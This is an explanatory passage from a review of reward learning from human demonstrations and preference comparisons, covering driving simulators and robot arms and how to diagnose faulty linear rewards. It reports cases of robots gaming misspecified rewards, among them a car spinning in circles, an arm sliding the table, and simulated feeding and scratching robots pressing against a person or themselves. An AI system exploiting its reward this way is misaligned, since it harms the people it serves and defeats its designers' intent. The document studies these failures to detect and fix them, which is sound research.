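| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind others (s) | Time close in front of others (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
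| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned rewards did not consistently exaggerate the human driving styles. The learned tailgater spent 12% more time close behind other cars than the human did, drove 15% slower and never got close in front of anyone, which on its own could suggest exaggeration. But the learned aggressive car spent 25% less time close in front of others than the human did, so it was milder in the behaviour that defined the style. The learned evasive car spent 60% more time close behind others, which is less evasive. Levine and Koltun describe the learned and human figures as similar, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary from one set of drives to another.

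Levine and Koltun used a Gaussian process for the driving task instead of a weighted sum, so the result is also not evidence about linear rewards. A linear reward over the same features could probably produce a tailgater too, since a positive weight on the bump behind a car rewards being there. The experiment didn't test whether that tailgater would follow more closely than the human did.

They did compare linear and nonlinear rewards on simpler tasks, where the true reward had a peak in the centre surrounded by four pits. When a simulated two-joint arm had only the coordinates of its tip as features, the nonlinear method recovered the reward and the linear one failed. In a navigation task with a grid of 25 bell-shaped features, which could represent the true reward well, both methods succeeded and the linear one needed fewer examples. As with following distance in the previous section, whether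 a weighted sum could work depended on the shape of the features.

Levine and Koltun's drivers were aggressive on purpose, but people can also demonstrate more aggressive driving than they want without realising it. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator (*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, 2018). In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route containing 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a light. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of the tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own, and another student's.

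The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was theirs. They changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the jerky steering that had let people in a pilot study recognise themselves. To compare styles, they averaged several driving measurements, including the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns, into a defensiveness score.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The difference between the students' preferred style and their own was statistically significant on two of the four test tasks. On another task, changing lanes around a slowing car and merging back, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

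On each task, between 80% and 93% of students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but much less with that of their real style (0.40).

Basu and colleagues did not learn a reward from these drives, but a program that fitted the demonstrations perfectly would reproduce the students' own following distances and turning speeds, which were often more aggressive than they liked as passengers. Better features would not correct this, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong weights.

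The study had only 15 participants, 12 of them between 18 and 24. The simulator did not move, which may have affected how people judged speed. Participants could choose only from the styles on offer, so the results show the direction of their preference better than its size. The main statistical test uses about 60 data points from the 15 people. One person's ratings on different tasks are probably related, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

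The gap between preferred and actual driving also varied across tasks (p = 0.010), so making every learned reward more cautious by a fixed amount could not correct for it.

Bıyık and Sadigh cite this study as a reason to use comparisons, which let people judge the car's driving without having to drive. Comparisons avoid copying someone's driving habits. However, participants in the comparison experiments watched small cars from above, and none of these studies checked whether people would give the same answers from the passenger seat.

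### A car that spun under a hand-written reward

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, mention a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and spun rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road. They cite a 2017 Twitter post by Mat Kelcey and give neither the reward formula nor any details of the simulator. They present the case as a warning about rewards that engineers write by hand, so it is not an example of a learned reward going wrong.

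The behaviour makes sense if the reward counted speed in any direction. A car circling at full speed would then score as well as one travelling along the road, and circling may be easier to learn because the car never has to follow a bend or avoid traffic. The heading feature in Sadigh's simulator, sin θ, would distinguish the two because it averages zero over a full circle and stays at 1 for a car that drives straight ahead. With any positive weight on heading, driving straight would score higher on speed and heading combined than circling at the same speed.

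Hand-written driving rewards are often linear as well, and engineers commonly find the weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes how eight rewards from published driving studies were developed, based on correspondence with their designers. In all eight cases, the designers wrote a linear reward, then changed the weights or the list of measurements until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. The paper's researchers knew of no work on the consequences of designing rewards this way.

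As a result, readers see only the final version. If an earlier set of weights made a car spin or stop dead, the engineer fixed it and probably never wrote it up. Papers often describe even the final version incompletely. Of the ten papers that the researchers examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward, its time step, the conditions that ended a drive and the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count). These gaps make it hard to say how often hand-written linear rewards produce extreme driving, and the rate can't be estimated from a story like the spinning car.

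### Linear rewards learned from real driving

None of these studies reports a learned linear reward that made a car swerve or speed. Two of them fitted linear rewards to driving on real roads, and both also used safety limits that were separate from the reward.

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used a Volkswagen prototype and 12 features, including acceleration, closeness to the lane centre and the kerb, and the difference between the car's speed and a target speed. One feature discouraged the car from creeping forward when it should stop completely, an example of how engineers add a feature to rule out a specific kind of bad driving.

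The planner generated about 4,000 possible drives in each planning cycle, and the learned reward ranked them. The researchers measured how far the highest-ranked drive was from a human driver's on the same stretch. Learned weights reduced the average distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones compared with random weights, and by 22% and 4% compared with weights an expert had tuned by hand.

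This is good evidence that a linear reward over well-chosen features can reproduce ordinary driving, but it is a weak test for extreme behaviour. Rosbach and colleagues recorded the data in static surroundings and switched off the recognition of other road users, so the test could not show whether the car would drive too close to them. During the playbacks used for training, they returned the car to the human's recorded position after every planning cycle, which stopped small errors from building up. The planner also applied its own constraints when it chose the final drive, so the reward alone did not determine how the car drove.

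In *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022) learned a separate reward for each of 42 drivers from recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used only stretches where the driver followed another car for at least 30 seconds, at 18 to 43 metres per second and never more than 120 metres behind. They divided speed and following distance into five bands each and gave each of the 25 combinations a feature equal to 1 when the car was in that combination and 0 otherwise.

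When each feature marks one combination of a speed range and a gap range, a weighted sum of the features works like a lookup table, so the reward can be highest at any combination. One driver's largest weight was on speeds of 28 to 33 metres per second and gaps of 24 to 48 metres. However, this approach needs 25 weights instead of a handful, and the reward is constant within each combination.

The flatness matters most for drivers who like to follow closely. Sheng and colleagues sorted the 42 drivers into four groups, one of which preferred relatively high speeds with short gaps. The shortest distance band runs from 0 to 24 metres, and a car travelling at 33 metres per second covers 24 metres in about 0.7 seconds. The reward is the same at 20 metres as at 2. If a driver's largest weight is on this band, nothing in the reward discourages the car from closing the gap almost completely.

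As a sensible precaution, the researchers gave their cruise controller a separate limit on how close it could get to the car in front, so its driving cannot show how close the learned reward alone would have taken the car. The learned reward favoured short gaps because the recorded drivers kept them, and the tailgating in Levine and Koltun's experiment also came from the recorded drivers.

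## Checking the behaviour: what learned rewards did on robot arms

In two studies, researchers optimised linear rewards learned from people and ran the results on a physical robot arm. In both, the arm often did something the participants did not want. In a third case, an arm lowers a cup straight to the table, but the researchers set the weights themselves.

### An arm that never reached for its goal

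Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a Fetch robot a reaching task. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal without hitting a block, and stay low to avoid knocking over other objects. As before, the three features were the gripper's average distances to the goal, the table and the block. Six of the participants had worked with robots before, but none had used this system.

Each participant trained the robot in two ways. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the gripper from a keyboard, and the program inferred the weights from those alone. In the other, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because, with a simulated user, they had brought the two methods about equally close to the true weights.

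The arm trained in simulation on each learned reward. The participants then watched the physical robot perform each resulting behaviour three times, in two layouts that differed from the training scene.

In many cases, the arm trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that several of the learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one of the test layouts, the block was closer to the robot than in training. Approaching the goal there lost more reward for nearing the block than it gained for nearing the goal, so the arm stayed away from the goal. The paper doesn't report how many participants' robots failed this way.

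The researchers also kept the physical table much lower than the simulated one to prevent collisions, and told participants about the difference. A large gap between the gripper and the table in these runs was therefore not a fault in the reward.

### How a weight can be harmless in one scene and not in another

The distances in this example are invented. A gripper starts 40 cm from its goal and can either stay there or move to the goal in a straight line at a steady speed. The block stands beside the goal, at right angles to the gripper's path. Moving cuts the gripper's average distance to the goal from 40 cm to 20 cm. The reward subtracts 0.6 for each centimetre of average distance to the goal and adds 0.9 for each centimetre of average distance to the block.

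| | Training: block 60 cm from the goal | Test: block 15 cm from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the block if the gripper stays | 72.1 cm | 42.7 cm |
| Average distance to the block if the gripper moves | 64.2 cm | 26.2 cm |
| Reward gained by nearing the goal | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Reward lost by nearing the block | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Net effect of moving | +4.9 | −2.9 |

In the training scene, moving scores higher than staying, so the weight on the block looks harmless. In the test scene, the same weights keep the gripper at its starting point. If the block's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.9, moving would score higher in both scenes, by 9.6 in the training scene and 7.0 in the test scene.

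Moving one centimetre towards the goal brings the gripper at most one centimetre closer to the block, so with these two features a straight move to the goal never lowers the reward as long as the goal's weight is at least as large as the block's. If the block's weight is larger, some layouts will keep the arm away from the goal. Even a gripper at the goal could then raise its reward by moving directly away from the block, because each centimetre adds 0.9 for distance from the block and subtracts only 0.6 for distance from the goal.

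The weights in the example are close to ones that researchers have used. For the simulated user in their Fetch experiments, Palan and colleagues set weights of −0.6 on distance to the goal, −0.3 on height and 0.9 on distance to the block. They chose values that seemed reasonable and did not tune them. If the features were plain distances on a common scale, as the paper's description suggests, this reward could also keep the arm from reaching its goal in some layouts.

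### Why the demonstrations gave too much weight to the block

Palan and colleagues describe the failure as a kind of overfitting to the training scene. When a block is far from the direct route, someone who cares a little about avoiding it may steer almost the same way as someone who cares a lot, so more demonstrations in the same scene would do little to tell them apart.

The learning formula may have made this worse. DemPref's starting distribution does not account for the other trajectories the person could have produced. In the training scene above, a person who ignores the block and goes straight to the goal still averages 64 cm from the block, and under the formula that distance counts as evidence that they want to be far from it. Comparisons avoid this problem because they depend only on the difference between two trajectories, so any distance the two share cancels out. Palan and colleagues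 do not discuss this possibility, and it applies to the five-demonstration method only if that method used the same formula.

Comparisons can also directly test the balance between goal and block. In one example question from the system, the arm moves towards the goal in one trajectory and away from it in the other. Both motions are jagged because finding an informative pair is a hard optimisation problem, and the search tends to stop at imperfect solutions. Neither the retreat nor the jerkiness came from a learned reward.

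Poor demonstrations may have contributed too. Many participants struggled with the keyboard, and one commented, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The study does not separate the effects of clumsy steering and training in a single scene.

### What the participants' ratings support

Participants favoured DemPref both when asked which robot had done the task better and when asked which system they would rather use for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for each). They did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the program to produce each question, and one found the questions hard to understand.

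The ratings are good evidence that people preferred this mix of one demonstration and 15 comparisons to these five demonstrations, but weaker evidence about demonstrations in general. The researchers had matched the two methods using a simulated user whose demonstrations came from an optimiser, and people steering from a keyboard probably produced worse ones. Palan and colleagues expect that more careful feature design and more varied training scenes would fix the demonstration-only method. They suggest that comparisons may be less affected by poor features and a lack of variety, but leave a rigorous test to future work.

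The later journal article by Bıyık and colleagues adds no evidence about how the arm behaves under a learned reward. It reports the same 15-person study and gives the same explanation for the failures. Its other experiment on the physical Fetch, with 12 people, tested only the comparison questions. In the driving and ball-tossing tasks, participants also judged trajectories optimised for their learned rewards. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch arm because optimising over its large range of possible actions would have taken too much computation.

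Replacing hand-designed features with a neural network does not remove the overfitting. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained networks to score a Franka arm's movements as it carried a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The input was 19 numbers giving the positions and orientations of the gripper and the things around it. When trained on few demonstrations, such networks tend to respond to details unrelated to what the demonstrator wants.

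Their remedy adds an instruction in everyday language, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model decides which of the 19 numbers the instruction concerns, and training then penalises the network if its score changes when the other numbers do. To test this, the researchers collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, who guided the physical arm by hand. For each learned reward, they selected the trajectory it scored highest in a test set and measured how far that trajectory fell short of the best one. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller than with a similar method that used the instruction but not the penalty. Because the selection was limited to existing trajectories, the test would not have revealed a more extreme movement outside that set.

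### A cup that drops straight to the table

An arm can also behave oddly when the weights are exactly as intended. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint JACO arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. In one task, they had to keep the cup close to the table. The feature for this task sums the distance between the robot's hand and the table over all time steps.

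When the reward depends only on this feature, the best trajectory immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it there. Most participants lowered it gradually instead, which Bobu and colleagues describe as a smoother and more natural motion.

As a simplified example of where the drop comes from, suppose a cup starts 50 cm above the table, the motion lasts six time steps, and the arm can lower the cup by at most 25 cm per step.

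| Motion | Height at each step (cm) | Summed height | Summed squared change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at once | 50, 25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 75 | 1,250 |
| Lower steadily | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 150 | 500 |

If the reward penalises summed height, the steady motion is penalised twice as much as the drop. Changing the size of the weight scales both penalties equally, so the drop still scores better. Reversing the sign would make the arm hold the cup as high as it could, the opposite of the task. The problem is therefore the feature, which counts every moment the cup spends above the table. If it measured only the final height, the two motions would score the same.

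The robot also had an efficiency feature, the sum of squared speeds, and giving it some weight would make the drop more gradual. In the example, the steady motion scores better than the drop once the efficiency penalty has more than a tenth of the weight on height. The optimal motion still descends fastest at the start, though, and is perfectly steady only if height has no weight. The gradual lowering that most people demonstrated is therefore closer to the optimum for efficiency than to the optimum for the feature they were supposed to teach.

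Bobu and colleagues conclude that this feature is hard for people to demonstrate well, but they acknowledge that the mathematical optimum may not match what people consider the best way to do the task. The first explanation would be a reason to collect more or better demonstrations, and the second would be a reason to rewrite the feature. Showing participants both motions and asking which they preferred would help decide between the explanations, but the researchers collected only demonstrations in this experiment.

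The drop itself came from an optimiser working with weights that the researchers had set, so it is not a case of a learned reward going wrong on a robot. It could easily become one. When the program combined all 12 demonstrations, it favoured the weighting that counts only distance to the table. A robot that planned with those weights would drop the cup at once, although most of its teachers had lowered it gradually. (The arm in the same paper that oscillated had a different problem: its program had misread people's physical corrections.)

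Palan and colleagues mention another arm with a badly chosen objective, in this case a hand-written reward. The simulated robot was supposed to slide a block across a table but learned to slide the table instead. They cite a software issue filed to have the table fixed in place, so part of the fault lay in the simulator.

### Mini-golf shots at the edge of the range

In the mini-golf task described earlier, a linear reward could never rank a target near the middle first. Bıyık and colleagues ran a study with ten people to test how much this mattered. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, then answered 15 comparison questions for each of three learning methods. The Fetch arm played the best shot under each learned reward, and the person rated that shot from 1 to 9.

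| Reward model | How the program chose questions | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Average rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | For information | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | At random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | For information | 74% | 6.9 |

The linear reward generally failed, though it occasionally received a high rating when someone's favourite target was near the edge of the arm's range. The researchers note that a linear reward would need several more features, such as the distance to each target.

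The first two models predicted people's answers equally well, but the linear model's shots got lower ratings. A comparison between two ordinary shots is weak evidence of which shot a reward ranks highest, and the robot plays only that one. The evidence for this gap is limited because each person answered only five test comparisons and the paper reports significance only for the third model's advantage over the other two.

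### How arms differ from cars

A car's driver controls steering and speed, while the Fetch and JACO arms each have seven joints. Remote controls often have fewer inputs than the arm has joints, which makes them unintuitive, so people demonstrating a task on an arm may be unable to produce the motion they want. In the driving study by Basu and colleagues, people drove competently but more aggressively than they liked to be driven. Practice or a better controller might improve demonstrations on the arm, but neither would change a driver's habits.

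The features also differ. Most of the simulated car's features are highest during ordinary driving. The arm's features are mostly distances, which keep rising or falling until the arm reaches a physical limit, so small errors in the weights can greatly change the arm's behaviour.

People also share fewer rules for judging a robot arm than for judging a car. Most would agree that a car shouldn't reverse in traffic, but there is no usual speed for lowering a cup. In a separate experiment on physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues expected participants to disagree about how the robot should do each task, so they chose the desired trajectory themselves and showed it to everyone beforehand. This gave them a fixed standard for measuring learning, but the experiment could not show which motions people would have found awkward.

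The Fetch failure resembles the car that began by reversing. Both probably happened because the reward put too much weight on avoidance relative to making progress. The researchers saw the arm's problem because they moved the block before testing. Katz and colleagues used a single traffic scene, so they could have missed a reward that fails only when another car is closer.

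## Finding the cause: wrong weights, wrong shape or a missing feature

An engineer can rarely tell the cause of bad behaviour from the behaviour alone. If an arm stays away from its goal, its reward may put too much weight on avoiding the block, as probably happened with the Fetch robot, or the reward may be sound and the optimiser may have stopped too early. Asking people for more comparisons could correct the weight but wouldn't fix the optimiser, so the engineer needs to find the cause first.

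| Cause | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed search | The behaviour changes when the optimiser starts elsewhere | A good trajectory scores higher than the one the optimiser returned | More starting points, longer training or another optimiser |
| Too little data | The program's remaining weight vectors differ widely | Optimising several of them gives different behaviour | Comparisons between those optimised trajectories |
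| Features that vary together | The data settle the sum of two weights but not the split | In the training pairs, the two features always differ together | Pairs in which only one of them differs, or questions about which feature mattered |
| Scenes too alike | The robot behaves well only in the training scene | Moving the objects brings out the bad behaviour | Teaching in varied scenes |
| Wrong shape | The person likes a middle value and the robot goes to an extreme | The person's preference reverses along one feature while the others stay fixed | A peaked feature or another new formula |
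| Missing feature | The person objects to something that no feature measures | The person consistently prefers one of two trajectories with equal feature values | A new feature |

Several causes can act at once, so the engineer should repeat the tests after each repair.

### Scoring the bad trajectory and a good one

The easiest test is to compare the bad trajectory with an acceptable one that the robot could have followed in the same scene, such as a demonstration. If the acceptable trajectory has the higher learned reward, the optimiser failed to find it. If the bad trajectory has the higher reward, the reward is at fault.

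In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) report both a faulty learned reward and failed training in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A neural network learned the reward from comparisons. With the smallest dataset, the runner trained on the learned reward scored 1,608 under it, while a much better runner trained on the true reward scored only 1,101, so the learned reward was wrong. With the largest dataset, the scores were 191 and 816, so the learned reward ranked the two runners correctly and the training had failed. The two failures looked similar under the true reward, where the poor runners scored 1,627 and 1,237, against 3,447 for the good one.

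Even if the good trajectory scores higher than the bad one, the reward may still be wrong, because a better search may find an equally bad trajectory that scores higher than both.

With a linear reward, the engineer can also break the difference in score into one term per feature, each equal to the weight times the difference in that feature. In the earlier arm example, the term for distance from the block outweighed the term for distance to the goal. The engineer can then see which weight made the bad behaviour score higher, but not why that weight is so large.

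### Optimising several plausible weightings

The program usually averages its remaining weight vectors before optimising behaviour, which hides how much they differ. The engineer can instead draw perhaps twenty of them, optimise behaviour for each and compare the results. If some produce good behaviour and others bad, the answers so far have not determined the weights. If all twenty produce the same bad behaviour, more answers of the same kind will probably not help.

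This test needs more than one scene. In the arm example, block weights of 0.3 and 0.9 gave the same behaviour in the training scene but different behaviour once the block had moved.

Comparing the trajectories is more useful than comparing the weights, because many weightings share nearly the same best trajectory. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors in the driving simulator. The vectors' distances from the true weights were spread evenly, but the quality of the resulting paths clustered around a few values. They define a learned path's error as its cost under the user's true weights, divided by the lowest possible cost, minus 1, so a path that costs 12 when the best costs 10 has an error of 0.2. Unlike the angle between weight vectors, this error can change from scene to scene, and in their simulations it better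 predicted how the learned weights would perform in new scenes.

A real person's true weights are unknown, but the engineer can treat each sampled weight vector in turn as the true one and calculate how badly the other vectors' trajectories would do. Wilde and colleagues use this to choose questions. They show the person two paths, each optimal under some plausible weighting, chosen so that confusing the two weightings would give the worst result. Bıyık uses a similar rule, with differences in reward instead of ratios of cost, and notes that it takes less computation than information gain because it does not sum over the possible answers.

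Asking a person to compare the learned reward's best trajectory with alternatives tests the reward where the optimiser relies on it. Suppose the reward gives that trajectory a 0.9 probability of winning in each of three different pairs. If the person rejects it all three times, the model had given that outcome a probability of 0.001. The engineer can then add the answers to the data and optimise again. If the behaviour improves, the program had too little data. If the weights swing from one bad extreme to another, the features are the more likely cause.

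### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward can correctly predict comparisons kept out of training, which is the usual check, and still fail when a robot optimises it. Tien and colleagues showed this with neural networks on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

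No people gave answers in this study. A program compared trajectories using each task's true reward. The trajectories came from a well-trained robot that took random actions some of the time, from never to always. The researchers built training sets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, then trained a new robot on each learned reward for a million time steps. These are the results for the largest set:

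| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward | Learned reward's score for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last column, the learned reward scores the worse robot higher on every task, which rules out a failed search as the main explanation. More data raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with the smallest set to 60.3% with the largest, but it barely helped in the other two tasks.

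The accuracy figures describe trajectories like those in the training set, but optimisation takes the robot to different states. Tien and colleagues measured the effect with a distance between reward functions that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. On the states in the training data, a large network was slightly closer to the true reward than a small one (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that robots reached while optimising the learned rewards, the large network was further away (0.707 against 0.598), so an engineer who checked only the training states would have picked the worse network.

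Two attempted repairs failed. The researchers penalised the robot for leaving the training distribution, but it seemed to exploit the penalty as well. They also collected fresh comparisons over fifty rounds. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest robot, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training. By the end, the reward predicted comparisons very well, but the robot still performed poorly. Fresh comparisons are therefore a good way to test a reward but may not fix it, at least for neural networks.

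The study's linear results are more encouraging, provided the feature list is short. With 2,000 comparisons and features chosen to match the true reward, robots succeeded 99.7% of the time in Feeding and 90.7% in Itch Scratching. The three Feeding features were distance to the mouth, food in the mouth and food on the floor. Results were worse in Reacher, where the robot earned −18.5 and a good score is about −3.75. The researchers attribute this to a missing feature. The true reward penalises large actions, but the linear reward included only distance to the target.

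They then added raw simulator readings, such as joint angles and contact forces, to the good features. Success fell as they added more readings, even though the good features were still included. In both assistive tasks the linear reward put a large weight on force, because the successful trajectories touched the person and most of the failed ones touched nothing. The feeding robot learned to press its spoon against the person's head or torso, and the scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base. This extreme behaviour did come from optimising a learned linear reward, but in simulation and with a mixture of designed features and raw readings. Adding every available measurement is therefore a risky way to fix a missing feature.

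### Features that vary together and scenes that are too alike

Force and success rose together in the feeding data, so the program gave force too much weight. If two features always change together by the same amount, no number of answers can separate their effects. Suppose that in every question, one trajectory has 0.5 more of both features than the other trajectory. The difference in reward is then 0.5 × (w₁ + w₂), so the weights (0.8, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.8) predict the same answers. An engineer can spot the problem before anyone answers by checking how strongly the feature differences correlate across the planned questions. Adding one pair of trajectories that differ only in the first feature would make the predictions differ.

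Sometimes the training scene contains no such pair. If the goal is always on the right, moving right and approaching the goal are nearly the same in every trajectory, so someone has to move the goal to separate the two.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks around both problems. They use "reward confusion" to mean that a learned reward depends on a feature that only occurred alongside the right one in the data. In three tasks, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Good trajectories end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the water is still wherever the agent stops. In the other tasks, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the key to fetch is usually yellow.

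Their remedy ranks selected trajectories and derives extra comparisons from the ranking (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). It had a higher average return than the other methods on five of the six tasks. In the task with a row of lava to cross, it averaged 17.7, against 8.7 for standard training on random pairs. The evidence is modest, since each average covers five runs and only one of the six comparisons with standard training reached p < 0.05. Choosing single pairs by information gain or volume removal did not reliably beat random pairs, so informative questions are not enough on their own. Standard training needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the new method, which used 300 answers in total. The rewards were Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their weights, so these results may not carry over to linear rewards.

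Changing the scene exposes this kind of confusion. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained image-based neural rewards to favour a simulated arm picking up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. A reward trained on this task alone predicted 83% of comparisons correctly, but only 17% after the researchers swapped the colours. Guessing would have given 50%, so the reward depended mostly on colour.

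Training one reward on four tasks, two of which had a larger blue cube, raised the figure after the swap to 53%. Adding a short reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") raised it to 96%. The method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation, then trains the network so that this direction accounts for the preference. A program supplied both the answers and the reasons, so the experiment does not show how well people's own explanations would work.

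### Asking which feature mattered

A linear reward over named features allows a simpler version of this idea. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the program asks which of two drives a person prefers, then which feature was most responsible for the difference. It models the second answer as

P(person names feature f) = exp(β × w_f × |ΔΦ_f|) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

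where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two drives in feature f. Take two features that both differ by 0.5, with β = 2.5. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) predict the same comparison answer, but the probability that the person names the first feature is 0.68 under one and 0.32 under the other. The second answer can therefore separate features that comparisons cannot. The formula uses the signed weight, so it gives a low probability to an important feature with a negative weight. Defining every feature so that higher is better avoids this.

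Ten people with driving experience answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten new scenes, they chose the drive from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time. Each feature question collected two answers instead of one, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the type. In a pilot, people also answered the comparisons more consistently when a feature question followed, although the program had chosen pairs that were easier to judge because they differed in fewer features.

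Participants could also answer "I don't know". In simulation, allowing that answer improved learning, but learning became much worse when the program took such answers into account when choosing questions. In the model, "I don't know" indicates that all the features contributed about equally. A person might also give that answer because the real reason is not on the list, so an engineer who sees it often should ask what the person had in mind.

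### Features whose weights the demonstrations leave unsettled

A feature is underspecified when the robot has it but the teaching data do not determine its weight. This can happen when the teacher is busy with something else during the demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The data cannot show whether the person didn't care about the laptop or just didn't manage to control the distance.

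Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …). When β₁ is zero, every value of w₁ fits the demonstrations equally well. The program finds such features by calculating how much each one varies across about ten demonstrations. A person who controls the distance to the laptop will keep it similar each time.

What counts as a lot of variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate teachers who attend to different subsets of the features to see how much each feature typically varies when a teacher attends to it and when a teacher ignores it. The program then compares the real demonstrations with both patterns and picks the most probable set of underspecified features. A language model first removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance to an apple, because people let those vary too.

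The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take that distance into account. When the program fits the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the original ones for the other features.

In simulation, up to five targeted demonstrations generally recovered the reward faster than demonstrations of randomly chosen features. In a study with 12 people and a physical Franka arm, the researchers compared three ways of asking for more demonstrations:

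| What the person received | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the underspecified feature | +0.021 |

The scale runs from 0 for the worst test trajectory to 1 for the best, so the gain is real but small. It also depends on how the program weights the demonstrations. When the program treated all demonstrations alike, the named-feature group's result fell to −0.017. When it applied the special weighting to all three groups, they no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. Naming the feature still changed what people did. Most reported concentrating on it, while those who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't show how often the detector finds it.

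The detector also fails when a feature stays constant only because the scene never changes. The program will treat the low variation as evidence of careful teaching, so the engineer still has to move the objects.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. It uses the same diagnosis to adjust the program's starting distribution over the weights. The program keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about underspecified ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. When it then chooses questions for information gain, it mostly asks about pairs that differ in the underspecified features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

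Across 20 simulated set-ups, the edited distribution gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people answering ten questions per task, the edited distribution and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. Explanations also lowered people's reported workload, from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. As before, the researchers gave the program the correct diagnosis.

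If the program wrongly marks a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good weight and needs several answers to recover it. Focusing people on one feature can also make the reward worse. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then deteriorated, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. Some participants noticed this too, and one was unsure how much priority the named feature should get.

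### When no weights will do

Neither of these methods can add a missing feature. They measure variation only in the listed features, ask only about those features and adjust only their weights. Without a feature for distance to the laptop, the robot cannot ask about that distance and may ask about the wrong feature instead. For example, someone who steers around the laptop may let the cup's height vary, and the program could then mark height as underspecified. New answers would settle the weight on height, but the arm would still pass over the laptop.

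For a linear reward, the engineer can test whether any weights would work. The good trajectory must score higher than every alternative the optimiser has found, so w · (Φ(good) − Φ(alternative)) must be positive for each one. A linear program can check whether any weight vector satisfies all of these inequalities. In the following-distance example, the person's two answers require the same weight to be both positive and negative, so collecting more answers would not help. People's demonstrations are rarely perfect, so the engineer should allow the good trajectory to score slightly below an alternative before blaming the features.

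If no weights work, either a feature has the wrong shape or a feature is missing. The engineer can test for a wrong shape by showing the person trajectories that differ mainly in one feature and checking whether their preference rises and then falls as that feature increases. The test for a missing feature uses two trajectories with nearly equal feature values. The reward predicts that the person will choose each about half the time, so a consistent preference means that they are responding to something the features do not capture. A low inferred β can point to either problem.

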